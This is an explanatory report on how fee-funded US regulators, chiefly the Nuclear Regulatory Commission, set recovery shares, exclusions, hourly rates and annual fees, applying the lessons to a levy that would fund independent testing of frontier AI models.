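# Cost-recovery formulas and automatic rate adjustment in fee-funded regulators, and their use for an AI evaluation levy

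## Fee-funded regulators and the gap between income and workload

A fee-funded regulator is a public body that covers some or all of its costs by charging the firms it oversees. In the United States, such bodies license nuclear reactors, review new medicines and supervise banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal User Fees* (2015) that some individual regulatory charges bring in more than $1 billion a year. Charging firms spares taxpayers, but it makes planning harder because the regulator usually has to set its fees before it knows how much work will arrive.

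### Three sources of money

A service fee is a charge to one firm for work the regulator does for that firm. For example, a drug company pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027 for each drug approval application that relies on clinical data, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a notice from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

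A levy is a compulsory charge on every firm in a regulated group, and a firm owes it whether or not it asked for any work that year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, collects one twice a year. It bases the amount partly on the assets a bank holds, not on the hours its examiners spend there. (Agencies have their own names for levies: this one is an "assessment", while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has an "annual fee".)

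The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, is funded by service fees, annual fees and an appropriation, which is money that the legislature votes to an agency, here from general tax revenue. Of the NRC's $971.5 million budget for fiscal 2026, the law excludes $152.6 million from recovery through fees. Taxpayers fund that part, which includes homeland security work and the fees that nonprofit universities do not pay. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts expected service fees, which are charged for work such as reviews and inspections, at $188.2 million and annual fees at $630.6 million. The annual fees are a levy, and they supply about 65% of the budget.

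A levy is close to a tax, and the line between them is blurry. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2008) sets out the usual distinction, in which a fee is tied to a voluntary request to the government, while a tax rests on the sovereign's power to raise revenue and nobody can opt out. A bank can avoid the Comptroller's assessment only by ceasing to be a national bank. But many service fees are voluntary only in this limited sense too, since nobody can run a radio station without paying for a licence. The name in the statute doesn't settle the question either, because courts look at how a charge works.

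A regulator can also charge fees without being funded by them. The Environmental Protection Agency charges manufacturers for certifying new engines, but the money goes into a special fund. EPA officials told GAO that Congress had never appropriated money from that fund for the certification programme. The fund held $370 million at the end of fiscal 2014, and annual appropriations paid for the work. The rest of this section covers regulators that may spend the fees they collect.

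### Prices first, work later

According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page, the agency published its fiscal 2027 drug fees on July 30, 2026, and emailed invoices for the year's levy on August 18, with full payment due by October 1, the first day of the fiscal year. An application filed at the end of that year can therefore arrive fourteen months after the FDA set the fee for it.

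Some regulators set their rates late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its fiscal 2026 fees on a budget that became law only in January 2026, almost four months into the year. The fee rule took effect on August 17, with about six weeks of the year left, and until then the NRC billed at the previous hourly rate of $318. The effect is similar to that of setting rates ahead of the work, because the rate charged for most of the year was based on other assumptions.

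The gap between fee income and workload matters largely because a regulator's costs mostly do not rise and fall with its caseload. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) warns that when collections drop, the costs of agencies funded largely or wholly by fees do not necessarily drop in proportion. One reason is that the law reserves some tasks for federal employees, and an agency needs longer to change their number than to change the number of contractors. Contracts can have the same effect. The US immigration service, which is funded almost entirely by application fees, signs year-long contracts at the start of the year but collects the fees over the following twelve months. An office with no spare staff cannot absorb a surge in cases, but idle staff raise the cost of every case.

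A fee-funded agency's work comes unevenly. During the 2009 recession, inventors filed fewer patent applications than the US Patent and Trademark Office had forecast, and owners kept fewer patents in force, so the office's fee collections fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* says that fee income may be more sensitive to economic swings, which complicates funding for the activities that depend on it.

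A regulator can also cause a swing in applications. In 2007 the immigration service announced that its fees would rise by an average of 86% in July, and applicants hurried to file at the old rates. A GAO review found that the service received twice as many applications in July as in June, and that the surge delayed the processing of 1.47 million of them. Income presumably jumped as well, since applications generally come with a fee. But a regulator can't use extra income to hire and train staff within the same month, and the service had collected those fees at rates it had already judged too low.

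### Two identities

Most of the devices that regulators use against this problem are changes to one of two simple identities. The first sets the price:

charge = revenue target / expected number of paying units

The revenue target is the total that the regulator aims to collect in a year, which it uses to calculate individual charges. A paying unit can be an application, an hour of staff time, a licensed reactor, a medicine on the market or a dollar of bank assets.

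The FDA's drug fees illustrate this division. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* explains that drug companies pay an application fee and a yearly "program fee" on certain approved products. Between fiscal 2026 and 2027, the base from which the FDA builds its revenue target rose by almost 6%, from $1,434,377,467 to $1,515,410,160. Yet RAPS reports that the application fee fell by 1.7% and the program fee by 5.7%. Unless the FDA's later adjustments to the base cancelled the increase, the expected number of fee-paying applications and products must have grown faster than the target. The effect is clearer for biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines). Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces Biosimilar User Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026) notes that these fees held steady or fell while the number of applications the FDA expected rose significantly.

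The other identity keeps track of the money:

closing reserve = opening reserve + receipts - spending

A regulator's reserve should include only money it is free to spend. At the end of fiscal 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission had $6.6 billion of past collections on its books that it could not spend without a vote of Congress, so it could not rely on them to cover a shortfall.

Once the regulator has fixed the charge, its receipts equal the revenue target multiplied by the ratio of actual to expected units. If there are a fifth fewer units than expected, receipts fall a fifth short of the target. The difference between receipts and spending goes into or comes out of the reserve. If the reserve runs out and receipts still don't cover spending, the regulator must do less work, find taxpayers' money or charge future payers more.

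### How a wrong forecast opens a gap

An imaginary regulator expects ten cases a year. It spends $8 million on salaries and buildings regardless of the number of cases, plus $0.2 million per case on outside testing, so it plans to spend $10 million. It starts the year with $2 million in reserve. It could raise the $10 million through a service fee of $1 million per case, or through a levy of $2 million on each of the five firms in its industry.

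| What happens | Receipts ($m) | Spending ($m) | Closing reserve ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as forecast, under either charge | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Service fee, 8 cases arrive | 8 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Service fee, 12 cases arrive | 12 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Levy, 8 cases arrive | 10 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Levy, 12 cases arrive | 10 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Either charge, testing costs $0.4m per case | 10 | 12 | 0 |
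| Levy, only 4 firms remain | 8 | 10 | 0 |

An error in forecasting the volume of work does the most damage under the service fee. Two fewer cases than forecast reduce income by $2 million but save only $0.4 million of testing. The gap equals the fixed costs multiplied by the percentage error in the forecast, which here is $8 million times 20%, or $1.6 million. A regulator whose costs all varied with its caseload would have no gap. Under the levy, the same error moves the reserve by only $0.4 million because receipts do not depend on the caseload, and the regulator runs short in a busy year rather than a quiet one. This fits what FDA officials told GAO, that their annual drug fees were stable and predictable and their application fees less so.

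(The healthy-looking $3.6 million in the busy year under the service fee assumes that staff hired for ten cases somehow finish twelve. If they can't, the regulator ends the year with cash and a queue, much as the immigration service did.)

Underestimating the cost per case opens the same $2 million gap under either charge, because the regulator promised a fixed price for work that turned out to cost more. It can protect itself by choosing a different paying unit. If it bills by the hour, as the NRC does for its service fees, the applicant pays the extra cost of a difficult case and knows less in advance about the final bill.

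The number of payers matters most when a levy falls on a small industry. If five firms pay equal shares and one closes or merges with another, the regulator loses a fifth of its income, though its work may not shrink at all. If the regulator keeps its target at $10 million the next year, each remaining firm's charge rises by 25%, from $2 million to $2.5 million, with no change in service. With a hundred payers, losing one would raise the charge for each of the others by about 1%.

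### Four criteria for judging a charge

A regulator could close all these gaps by overcharging, so a balanced budget can't be the only test. GAO's 2008 design guide offers four criteria, which GAO also used to assess the immigration fees.

Efficiency concerns how a charge affects behaviour. Payers who bear the cost of a service request it only when it is worth that much to them, and an agency that has to add up its costs has more reason to hold them down. GAO gives the example of the FDA, where too high an application fee could discourage companies from developing drugs, while too low a fee encourages them to overuse the agency's time.

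Equity means that everyone pays a fair share, but GAO gives two meanings of "fair" that can conflict. It can mean that those who benefit from a service pay what it costs to provide, or that those who can afford more pay more. Exemptions and reduced rates for small firms follow the second meaning, and someone else has to make up the difference.

Revenue adequacy is the extent to which collections cover the intended share of costs over time, and GAO's definition also includes stability from year to year. The US harbour maintenance charge, set at 0.125% of cargo value, raised too much in fiscal 2007. It brought in over $506 million more than the government spent on harbour maintenance, because trade had grown faster than maintenance costs. The federal fuel tax raised too little, because Congress had left it at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 while inflation reduced what the money could buy. Both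 flat and percentage charges need to be reviewed to keep them in line with costs.

Administrative burden covers what the agency spends on collecting and enforcing the charge, plus what payers spend on complying with it.

GAO acknowledges that its four criteria often conflict and that policymakers will weigh them differently. Hourly billing links each payment closely to the work behind it, but it requires timesheets and makes income unsteady. A flat levy on a handful of firms is cheap to collect and provides steady income, but a firm that generates half the work may pay no more than the others. The criteria also suit a levy less well than a service fee. Efficiency, as GAO describes it, depends largely on payers being able to respond to the price by asking for less, and a firm cannot reduce a flat levy that way. None of the four criteria covers the regulator's independence from those who pay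 it. GAO addressed this in its 2015 study, noting that openness and stakeholder involvement can help avoid the appearance that payers have undue influence. Independence should arguably be a fifth criterion for a body whose purpose is to give an independent verdict.

### What an AI evaluation levy would pay for

An evaluation levy charges the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, to pay for an independent body to test those models. The money would go on specialist staff, computing tools, security and red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. A bill with a testing requirement has been before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). Workload, cost per model and the number of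 payers are all hard to forecast for such a levy. The workload depends on when developers choose to release models, which is irregular. The cost per model changes as the tests change, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a set of approved methods that can be updated as the technology advances. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that a proposed California commission with wider duties than testing would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, but listed the number of regulated companies among the unknowns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, about as few payers as in the imaginary industry above. A funding shortfall could lead to models being released before their tests are finished, as well as to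 longer queues. The same paper examines a proposal for mandatory government evaluation before release, under which a developer may go ahead if the evaluator misses its deadline, as it could if it were short of staff in a busy quarter.

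## What share of its costs a regulator must recover

A regulator cannot set a revenue target until someone decides how much of its budget firms should pay for. Recoverable costs are the part of the budget that the law requires or allows the regulator to collect from firms. The recovery share is recoverable costs divided by the whole budget.

Under full recovery, firms pay all of the regulator's costs. Under partial recovery, the law sets a lower percentage, regardless of how the regulator spends the money. Under full recovery less exclusions, the law names activities that taxpayers will fund and firms pay for the rest, so the share depends on how much the regulator spends on each.

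The difference shows when the budget grows. Suppose a regulator spends $85 million on overseeing the firms that pay it and $15 million on other public work. Firms would pay these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Budget | Full recovery | 90% recovery | Full recovery less exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85m oversight, $15m public work | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Public work doubles to $30m | 115 | 103.5 | 85 |
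| Oversight grows to $100m instead | 115 | 103.5 | 100 |

Under a flat 90% recovery rate, firms pay 90 cents of every extra dollar the regulator spends, whatever the purpose. If the costs of public work are excluded instead, firms pay nothing towards new public work, but they pay the full cost of any increase in their own oversight.

### How the NRC's mandate changed

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 authorises federal agencies to charge identifiable recipients for the cost of serving them. These charges fall well short of a regulator's full costs, because work such as writing rules has no single recipient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects its service fees to cover about 19% of its fiscal 2026 budget.

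Congress therefore added annual fees. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Fees Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2005), a report on a bill to renew the NRC's fee powers, gives the history up to that point. A law enacted in 1986 told the NRC to collect annual fees that, together with its service fees, would not exceed 33% of its costs. Congress then raised the figure to 45%. (The committee describes 45% as an upper limit, while the NRC's own history describes it as a minimum.)

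The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 raised the mandate to about 100% from fiscal 1991, excluding only money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which pays for work on spent fuel disposal. For fiscal 1999, the NRC had to recover about $449.6 million, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, GAO's review of that year's fee rule. To collect this much, the NRC extended annual fees from reactors to users of radioactive materials, including hospitals and industrial radiographers.

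Many licensees complained, and in 1992 Congress ordered a review. In its 1994 report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged that the rule made licensees pay for activities that did not serve them. It recommended removing certain costs from the fee base, which it calculated would reduce recovery to 90%. Congress did not act on the recommendation, and the Senate never approved a 1998 bill to exclude such costs. In 2000 Congress lowered the percentage instead. According to the NRC's archived page *License Fees*, the rate fell to 98% in fiscal 2001, then to 96%, 94%, 92% and finally 90% in fiscal 2005. The final rate matches the NRC's 1994 estimate of recovery after removing specific costs, but it does not adjust when those costs change.

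| Fiscal years | What the NRC had to recover |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 33% |
| 1988–1990 | 45% |
| 1991–2000 | About 100%, less Nuclear Waste Fund money |
| 2001–2004 | 98%, falling by two points a year |
| 2005–2020 | About 90%, after leaving out certain amounts |
| 2021 onwards | About 100%, less excluded activities |

Even when the rule was 90%, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovered a smaller share of its total costs because it excluded some money before applying the percentage. By fiscal 2015, the exclusions covered the Nuclear Waste Fund, general homeland security work and some nuclear waste work, according to the commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015* (2015).

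The mandate has also come close to lapsing. In July 2005 the Senate committee warned that recovery would drop to about 33% at the end of the year unless Congress acted. Licensees owed $540.7 million for fiscal year 2005, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for FY 2005* (2005), so a drop from 90% to 33% would have shifted roughly $340 million a year to taxpayers.

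### The rule today

Since October 1, 2020, the NRC has had to collect, as nearly as practicable, its total budget authority (the money Congress allows it to commit in a year) less the budget authority for excluded activities. The often-quoted 90% no longer applies. The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act*, or NEIMA, repealed the fee section of the 1990 act from that date, as the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* records. NEIMA became law in January 2019, and Congress last amended it in 2024. One stated purpose of the change was to fund the NRC without unfairly burdening existing licensees when workload forecasts prove wrong or reactors close early.

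For fiscal 2026 the calculation is:

$971.5m budget - $152.6m exclusions = $818.9m recoverable costs

$818.9m / $971.5m = 84.3%

In fiscal 2025, the budget was $944.1 million. After $137.1 million of exclusions, the regulator had to recover $807.0 million, or 85.5% of the budget. Between the two years, the budget grew by $27.4 million and the exclusions by $15.5 million, so taxpayers covered more than half of the growth.

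The NRC now has to collect less under NEIMA's "100 percent" rule than it would have under the earlier "90 percent" rule. The fiscal 2015 formula would exclude about $17.0 million of the 2026 budget and apply 90% to the rest. That gives $859 million, which is 88.4% of the budget and about $40 million more than NEIMA requires.

### What the NRC excludes

The exclusions in the fiscal 2026 fee rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fall into these groups. Agreement States have agreed with the NRC to regulate certain radioactive materials themselves.

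| Excluded work | 2025 ($m) | 2026 ($m) | Why licensees do not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support and oversight of Agreement States | 22.3 | 24.9 | The states regulate these users |
| International activities | 31.4 | 22.3 | The work serves foreign and export policy |
| Overhead on advanced-reactor reviews | none | 19.4 | Congress wants cheaper reviews for new designs |
| Rules and methods for advanced reactors | 23.8 | 19.2 | The future users are mostly not licensees yet |
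| Homeland security and work for other federal bodies | 16.5 | 17.0 | The work serves the country or another agency |
| Fee exemption for nonprofit universities | 18.2 | 13.7 | The NRC exempts them |
| Costs not recovered from small firms | 10.1 | 10.4 | The NRC limits their fees |
| General decommissioning and clean-up | 6.2 | 10.4 | The work is unrelated to operating reactors |
| Research reactors, medical isotope plants and similar facilities | 1.3 | 7.5 | Most of these facilities owe no annual fee |
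| Uranium recovery and unregistered licensees | 4.3 | 6.9 | Agreement States oversee most uranium recovery sites |
| Other | 3.0 | 1.0 | Mostly old contaminated sites and, in 2025, grants |

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the licensing of advanced reactors, added exclusions that took effect in fiscal 2026. They cover international export and innovation work ($20.6 million), overhead on advanced-reactor reviews ($19.4 million), and permits for demonstration reactors on certain federal sites, to which the NRC assigned no money that year. The review overhead is the larger real change, because much of the international exclusion looks like relabelling. The NRC was already excluding $31.4 million of international work in fiscal 2025, and that older exclusion fell to $1.7 million when the new one took effect.

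Half of the total, $76.4 million, is for "fee-relief activities", which NEIMA lets the Commission identify. In fiscal 2026 the Commission expanded its exclusion for medical isotope plants to cover more of the work on research reactors and similar facilities. The agency can therefore change the share of its costs that it recovers through fees, although Congress still has to appropriate the tax money that replaces them.

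### Should payers fund work that benefits others?

The case for exclusions runs roughly as follows:

1. A regulator should charge a firm only for work that benefits the firm or that the firm makes necessary.
2. Some of a regulator's work does neither for the firms that pay its levy.
3. Under full recovery those firms pay for that work anyway, because the levy collects whatever service fees leave over.
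4. So the law should take that work out of recoverable costs, and taxpayers should fund it.

Step 3 describes how a residual fee works. In its 1994 report, the NRC largely accepted step 2 and named international activities, the Agreement State programme, and the exemptions for universities and federal agencies.

Step 1 is harder, because those who benefit from work are not always those who make it necessary. Asking who makes the work necessary is the better test, because the public benefits from every reactor inspection, and excluding costs for public benefit would leave little to recover. NEIMA's treatment of security is consistent with this test. Taxpayers fund the NRC's general homeland security work, while the costs of security inspections and of background checks stay recoverable.

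The 1994 report also considered a complaint that fees were based on the NRC's costs rather than on the benefit licensees felt they received. It found that the complaint had merit for the materials programme. But a fee formula could hardly use perceived benefit, since every payer would have a reason to understate it.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the previous steps, because even if licensees shouldn't pay for a piece of work, someone other than taxpayers could. Agreement States, for instance, could pay for the support they receive. Discounts for small firms are based on ability to pay, and a legislature could just as well fund them by charging large firms more.

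### The risk of annual budget politics

The main objection to exclusions is that the excluded work then depends on tax money that legislators must approve each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* show that the exclusions, then $152.1 million, equaled the net appropriation to the dollar.

Congress votes on the NRC's whole budget, including the part that fees cover, so it can cut recoverable work too. But if it takes $1 million out of reactor oversight, the NRC collects $1 million less in fees and the Treasury is no better off. If it takes $1 million out of an activity excluded from fee recovery, taxpayers save the full amount. A legislature looking for savings therefore has more reason to cut the excluded work.

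The evidence from fiscal 2026 is mixed. Funding for a $2.0 million grant programme for minority-serving institutions fell to zero. Funding for international work, counting the old and new budget lines together, fell by $9.1 million. Congress told the NRC to fund a university programme from $12.4 million of unspent balances. But funding for Agreement State support rose from $9.6 million to $14.2 million, and for general decommissioning from $6.2 million to $10.4 million. Two years of figures can't show that exclusion caused any of these changes.

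Some exclusions also expire. Under the statute as published by FindLaw, current to January 2024, the exclusion for advanced-reactor rules and methods ends on January 1, 2031, and the NRC must report before then on whether the exclusion is still needed. Without it, the recovery share in fiscal 2026 would have been 86.3%, and licensees would have paid $19.2 million more.

### Research on new test methods

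The NRC allocates the cost of its research according to who will use it. It charges licensees of operating reactors for research on steam generators, corrosion cracking and computer codes, since the results apply to their plants. Taxpayers fund its preparations for reviewing advanced reactors. Otherwise, current licensees would be paying to prepare the regulator to license their future competitors.

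On that test, most of an AI evaluator's research belongs in the levy, because the developers who pay it will need the new tests for their next models. Relying on tax money for this research would also be risky, because a legislature can put it off for a year without any immediate failure, and the evaluator would then be testing new models with old tools. The case for tax money is stronger for work that mainly serves others, such as helping foreign governments set up their own testing.

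### Work on firms that are exempt

A regulator must still oversee the firms it exempts from a levy. Of the 29 research reactors and similar facilities operating under NRC licences, 27 owe no annual fee, and the other two pay $98,200 each. The NRC excluded $7.5 million from this group's fees. If it had instead recovered that full amount through annual fees, the two paying facilities would each have owed about $3.75 million more.

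The NRC makes a similar correction for shared costs. Five certificates for transport packages benefit all 29 members of the group, but only two members pay. The NRC therefore counts the five certificates as 0.3 of a certificate when it divides up the cost, so that those two are not charged for the share of the other 27.

An evaluation levy with five payers would have the same problem. Suppose the evaluator spends $5 million testing models from exempt developers, such as university laboratories. A residual levy split equally would add $1 million to each payer's bill. That is tolerable when exempt work is rare. If exempt developers accounted for much of the testing, the payers could fairly object that they were funding a public programme. Excluding the cost of exempt work from the amount the levy must recover would meet that objection.

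### Applicants with no income yet

A company designing its first reactor may need years of review before it sells any electricity. Advanced-reactor applicants now pay $154 an hour instead of the usual $337 because the ADVANCE Act leaves overhead out of their rate. One commenter on the fee rule asked whether existing licensees would make up the difference. The NRC replied that the statute excludes those costs from what the agency must recover through fees, so taxpayers pay them.

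The fairness argument for exclusions does not support this one. The applicant asks for the review, benefits from it and makes it necessary, so under step 1 it should pay in full. The discount is a subsidy to encourage new designs and needs to be defended on that ground. The exclusion does at least keep existing licensees from paying for the discount.

A subsidy also gives firms a reason to rearrange their work to qualify. *Implementing the ADVANCE Act*, a critique by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, argued that the NRC had read the eligibility rules too narrowly when it proposed the discount. The reduced rate excluded some activities, such as certifying a design, and the paper warned that developers might pursue licences out of order to get the lower rate. If an AI evaluator charged young companies less, a large developer could, for instance, release a model through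 a new subsidiary to qualify. AI developers also have less need for a discount, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

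## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turns a budget into fees

The NRC has $818.9 million in recoverable costs for fiscal 2026, and its annual fee collects whatever its service fees do not. The agency therefore has to price its staff's time and forecast its service fees before it can set the annual fee.

### The price of an hour

The hourly rate covers much more than the pay of the person doing the review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates it like this:

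hourly rate = (direct staff pay + programme support + agency support) / direct staff hours

Direct staff do the core work, such as licensing, inspection and research. Programme support pays for their supervisors, assistants and travel. Agency support covers the commissioners' offices, computing, rent, security and the inspector general. For fiscal 2026 the figures are:

($361.3m + $115.3m + $312.3m) / 2,343,090 hours = $788.9m / 2,343,090 hours = $337

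Only about $154 of the $337 is direct staff pay. The rate leaves out contractors who work directly on a case, because the NRC generally bills for them separately.

The hours come from 1,582.1 full-time posts at 1,481 hours of direct work each. The rest of the 2,087-hour federal work year goes to leave, training and general administration. In the work papers published with its proposed rule in March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted about 2,115,000 hours of direct work out of 2,980,000, or 71%, and 71% of 2,087 is 1,481. The NRC used three years of timesheets for this estimate so that one unusual year would not change the rate much.

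The NRC charges a flat fee for many small licences, equal to the average staff hours for that type of case multiplied by the hourly rate. A new licence for industrial radiography takes 36.4 hours on average, so it costs about $12,300. The NRC rechecks these averages every two years.

### What service fees leave over

To forecast its service fees, the NRC starts from the latest four quarters of bills and adds its divisions' projections of the work to come. For fiscal 2026 it expects $188.2 million. At $337 an hour that would be about 558,000 hours, or just under a quarter of all direct staff hours. (This is only a rough guide, since service fees also include contractors' charges and some hours at the lower rate for advanced reactors.)

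The rest of the calculation is short:

$818.9m recoverable costs - $188.2m service fees = $630.7m

$630.7m + $4.5m - $4.6m = $630.6m annual fees

The second line contains the billing adjustments. The NRC expects $4.5 million of this year's invoices to still be unpaid when the year ends, so it adds that amount to what it needs to collect. It then subtracts the $4.6 million it expects to receive for last year's invoices. It bases both estimates on four years of payment records.

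These adjustments deal only with late payment. They do not compare what the NRC spent last year with what it charged. If service fees came in $10 million below forecast, the calculation would not add the shortfall to next year's annual fees. The low bills would probably reduce the next forecast of service fees, which would raise annual fees from then on, but this would not recover the earlier shortfall.

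A higher hourly rate doesn't raise the NRC's fee-recovery target, because the budget and the exclusions set that target. If billed hours stay the same, a $19 increase in the hourly rate brings in roughly $10.6 million more in service fees over a full year, and annual fees fall by the same amount.

### Dividing the remainder

NEIMA requires the NRC to allocate annual fees "fairly and equitably" and to keep them reasonably related to the cost of regulatory services. Splitting $630.6 million equally among everyone who holds a licence would charge a hospital as much as a nuclear power station. So each year the NRC goes through its budget in detail, assigns the costs to classes of licensee and recounts the licensees in each class, a process it calls "rebaselining".

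The work papers give an example of the first step. In the March proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigned 1,199.2 posts to operating power reactors. At $497,208 per post, including a share of overhead, these came to $596.3 million. Contracts added $86.1 million, bringing the budget for the class to $682.3 million.

In the final rule that budget is $682.4 million, and the fee follows from it:

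1. Subtract the $158.6 million that the NRC expects reactors to pay in service fees, leaving $523.8 million.
2. Add $3.9 million for the class's share of work on transport packages and low-level waste.
3. Subtract $0.1 million in billing adjustments, leaving $527.6 million.
4. Divide by 95 reactors, which gives $5.554 million each.

Every operating reactor also owes $325,000 as a member of the fee class for spent fuel storage and decommissioning, so its combined annual fee is $5.879 million.

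The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses different methods to divide the costs within each class:

| Class | Payers | Annual fees ($m) | How the NRC divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating power reactors | 95 | 527.6 | Equally |
| Materials users | About 2,200 | 47.3 | By typical application and inspection costs |
| Spent fuel storage and decommissioning | 124 | 40.3 | Equally |
| Fuel facilities | 8 | 23.0 | By estimated regulatory effort |
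| Transport packages | Department of Energy | 2.4 | One payer |
| Uranium recovery | Department of Energy and one company | 0.2 | By a fixed split of shared costs |
| Research reactors and similar facilities | 2 | 0.2 | Equally |

(These amounts add up to about $641 million, not $630.6 million. The difference matches the $10.4 million in discounts for small firms that taxpayers fund.)

The NRC's fees for fuel facilities show how a regulator can charge a few dissimilar firms different amounts. The NRC gives each type of facility points for the regulatory effort it requires, with separate scores for safety and safeguards (measures to protect and account for nuclear material). The two plants that handle highly enriched uranium together have 88 of the 189 safety points and 91 of the 164 safeguards points, so they pay 88/189 of the class's $12.2 million in safety costs and 91/164 of its $10.6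 million in safeguards costs. Including a small waste charge, each plant pays $5.827 million, while a plant that handles low-enriched uranium pays $1.975 million.

The scores cover only work that the NRC can't bill to one firm, such as rules and guidance. A plant that has more inspections than usual pays for them in service fees, and its score stays the same.

With 2,200 materials users, the NRC relies on a proxy instead. It assumes that a licence that takes longer to review and inspect also generates more general work:

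annual fee = 1.36 × (application fee + yearly inspection cost) + 2.09 × yearly inspection cost

The NRC also adds a small waste charge. The yearly inspection cost is the average cost of an inspection divided by the number of years between inspections. The NRC sets the two multipliers each year solely to make the class's fees add up to its costs.

### Fewer staff, dearer hours

Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the costs in the hourly rate fell by 3.3%, but the rate rose by 5.9%, from $318 to $337. Direct staff hours had fallen by 8.7%, so each remaining hour had to carry more of the cost. Dividing each part of the cost by the hours shows where the increase came from:

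| Part of the rate | Cost in 2025 ($m) | Cost in 2026 ($m) | Per hour in 2025 | Per hour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct staff pay | 380.5 | 361.3 | $148.2 | $154.2 |
| Programme support | 121.5 | 115.3 | $47.3 | $49.2 |
| Agency support | 313.8 | 312.3 | $122.2 | $133.3 |
| Total | 815.8 | 788.9 | $317.8 | $336.7 |

Agency support accounts for about $11 of the $19 increase, even though the NRC spent slightly less on it. One commenter on the proposed rule asked why this cost had barely changed when the agency had lost so many people. The NRC replied that it still had to maintain its infrastructure, including computer systems, buildings and security, and that the cost of doing so does not fall in proportion to staff.

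The NRC attributes the loss of about 121 direct posts mainly to a government-wide resignation programme and other voluntary departures. Part of the fall came from the new exclusion for international work, which removed some posts from the calculation. Hours per post also fell, from 1,507 to 1,481, partly because the years of the COVID-19 emergency, when staff took less leave, were dropping out of the average.

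A review that takes the same number of hours as it did last year will therefore cost the applicant 5.9% more. A body that tests AI models could face the same problem if developers hired away its staff, because it would still have to pay for its secure premises and computing equipment.

### Less billable work, higher annual fees

Each reactor's annual fee rose by $235,000, or 4.4%, between fiscal 2025 and 2026. The published totals allow a rough breakdown:

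| Change from 2025 to 2026 | Effect on each reactor's fee |
|---|---|
| Forecast service fees fell from $174.1m to $158.6m | +$163,000 |
| The class's budget rose from $668.9m to $682.4m | +$142,000 |
| Transport, waste and billing adjustments fell by $1.5m | -$16,000 |
| One more reactor joined the class | -$56,000 |

(The effects add up to $233,000 because the published totals are rounded.)

The drop in forecast service fees was the largest cause. Fees fell partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found ways to review licence renewals in far fewer hours. It had also finished reviewing NuScale's small reactor design, and a government shutdown had reduced the work it could bill for. The class's budget did not fall by enough to offset the lost service fees, so the difference went into the annual fee.

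This affects reactor owners unequally. An owner renewing a licence pays less for the review, which may outweigh the higher annual fee. An owner with nothing under NRC review gets only the higher annual fee. Efficiency in billable work lowers the total that licensees pay only if the regulator's budget falls too. Otherwise, the amount one licensee saves is added to the annual fees that all licensees pay.

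The increase in the class's budget had little to do with how much work reactors generated. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work papers, the proposal assigned 65 fewer posts to reactors than the year before but $22.9 million more in contracts. The NRC says the main reasons for the higher budget include construction for an office relocation, security tools and research.

### When the number of payers changes

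At the end of fiscal 2025, Connecticut became an Agreement State and took over regulating its materials users. The number of materials users paying the NRC fell from about 2,300 to about 2,200, while the total they had to pay rose from $46.7 million to $47.3 million.

On those rounded figures, the average fee rose by about 6%, and the loss of payers alone accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of that. Fees rose in every category. A typical radiographer's fee went from $31,700 to $34,300, and a smaller medical user's from $21,600 to $23,300. The NRC attributes the increases mainly to the departure of Connecticut's licensees and to a larger share of the cost of transport packages.

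When some licensees leave a class, much of the cost of regulating that class remains, because writing a rule for 2,200 licensees takes about as much work as writing it for 2,300.

When a reactor joins the operating class, the same total is split among more reactors, so each owes less. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the class, which increased the number of reactors from 94 to 95. If 94 reactors had shared the same $527.6 million, each would have owed $5.613 million, about $59,000 more. Two other closed plants may also restart.

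### Classes with one or two payers

An unexpected cost of $25,000 adds about $260 to each reactor's bill in a class this large, but it nearly doubled a company's annual fee in the uranium recovery class.

That class consists of the Department of Energy, which looks after old uranium mill sites, and a single commercial licensee, which extracts uranium by pumping liquid through the ore underground. The department pays for the work on its own sites plus 10% of the class's shared costs, and the company pays the other 90%. The NRC has a scoring system for this class too, but the company always gets 100% of the points because it is the only one scored.

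Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the shared costs rose from $30,727 to $55,937. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributes the increase, which equals about 75 hours of staff time at its hourly rate, mainly to changes in inspection procedures. The company's annual fee rose 82%, from $27,700 to $50,300. The unusual year may have been 2025, since the fee was $53,200 in 2024. But a fee that nearly halves one year and nearly doubles the next is still hard to budget for, even if the amounts are small for a mining company.

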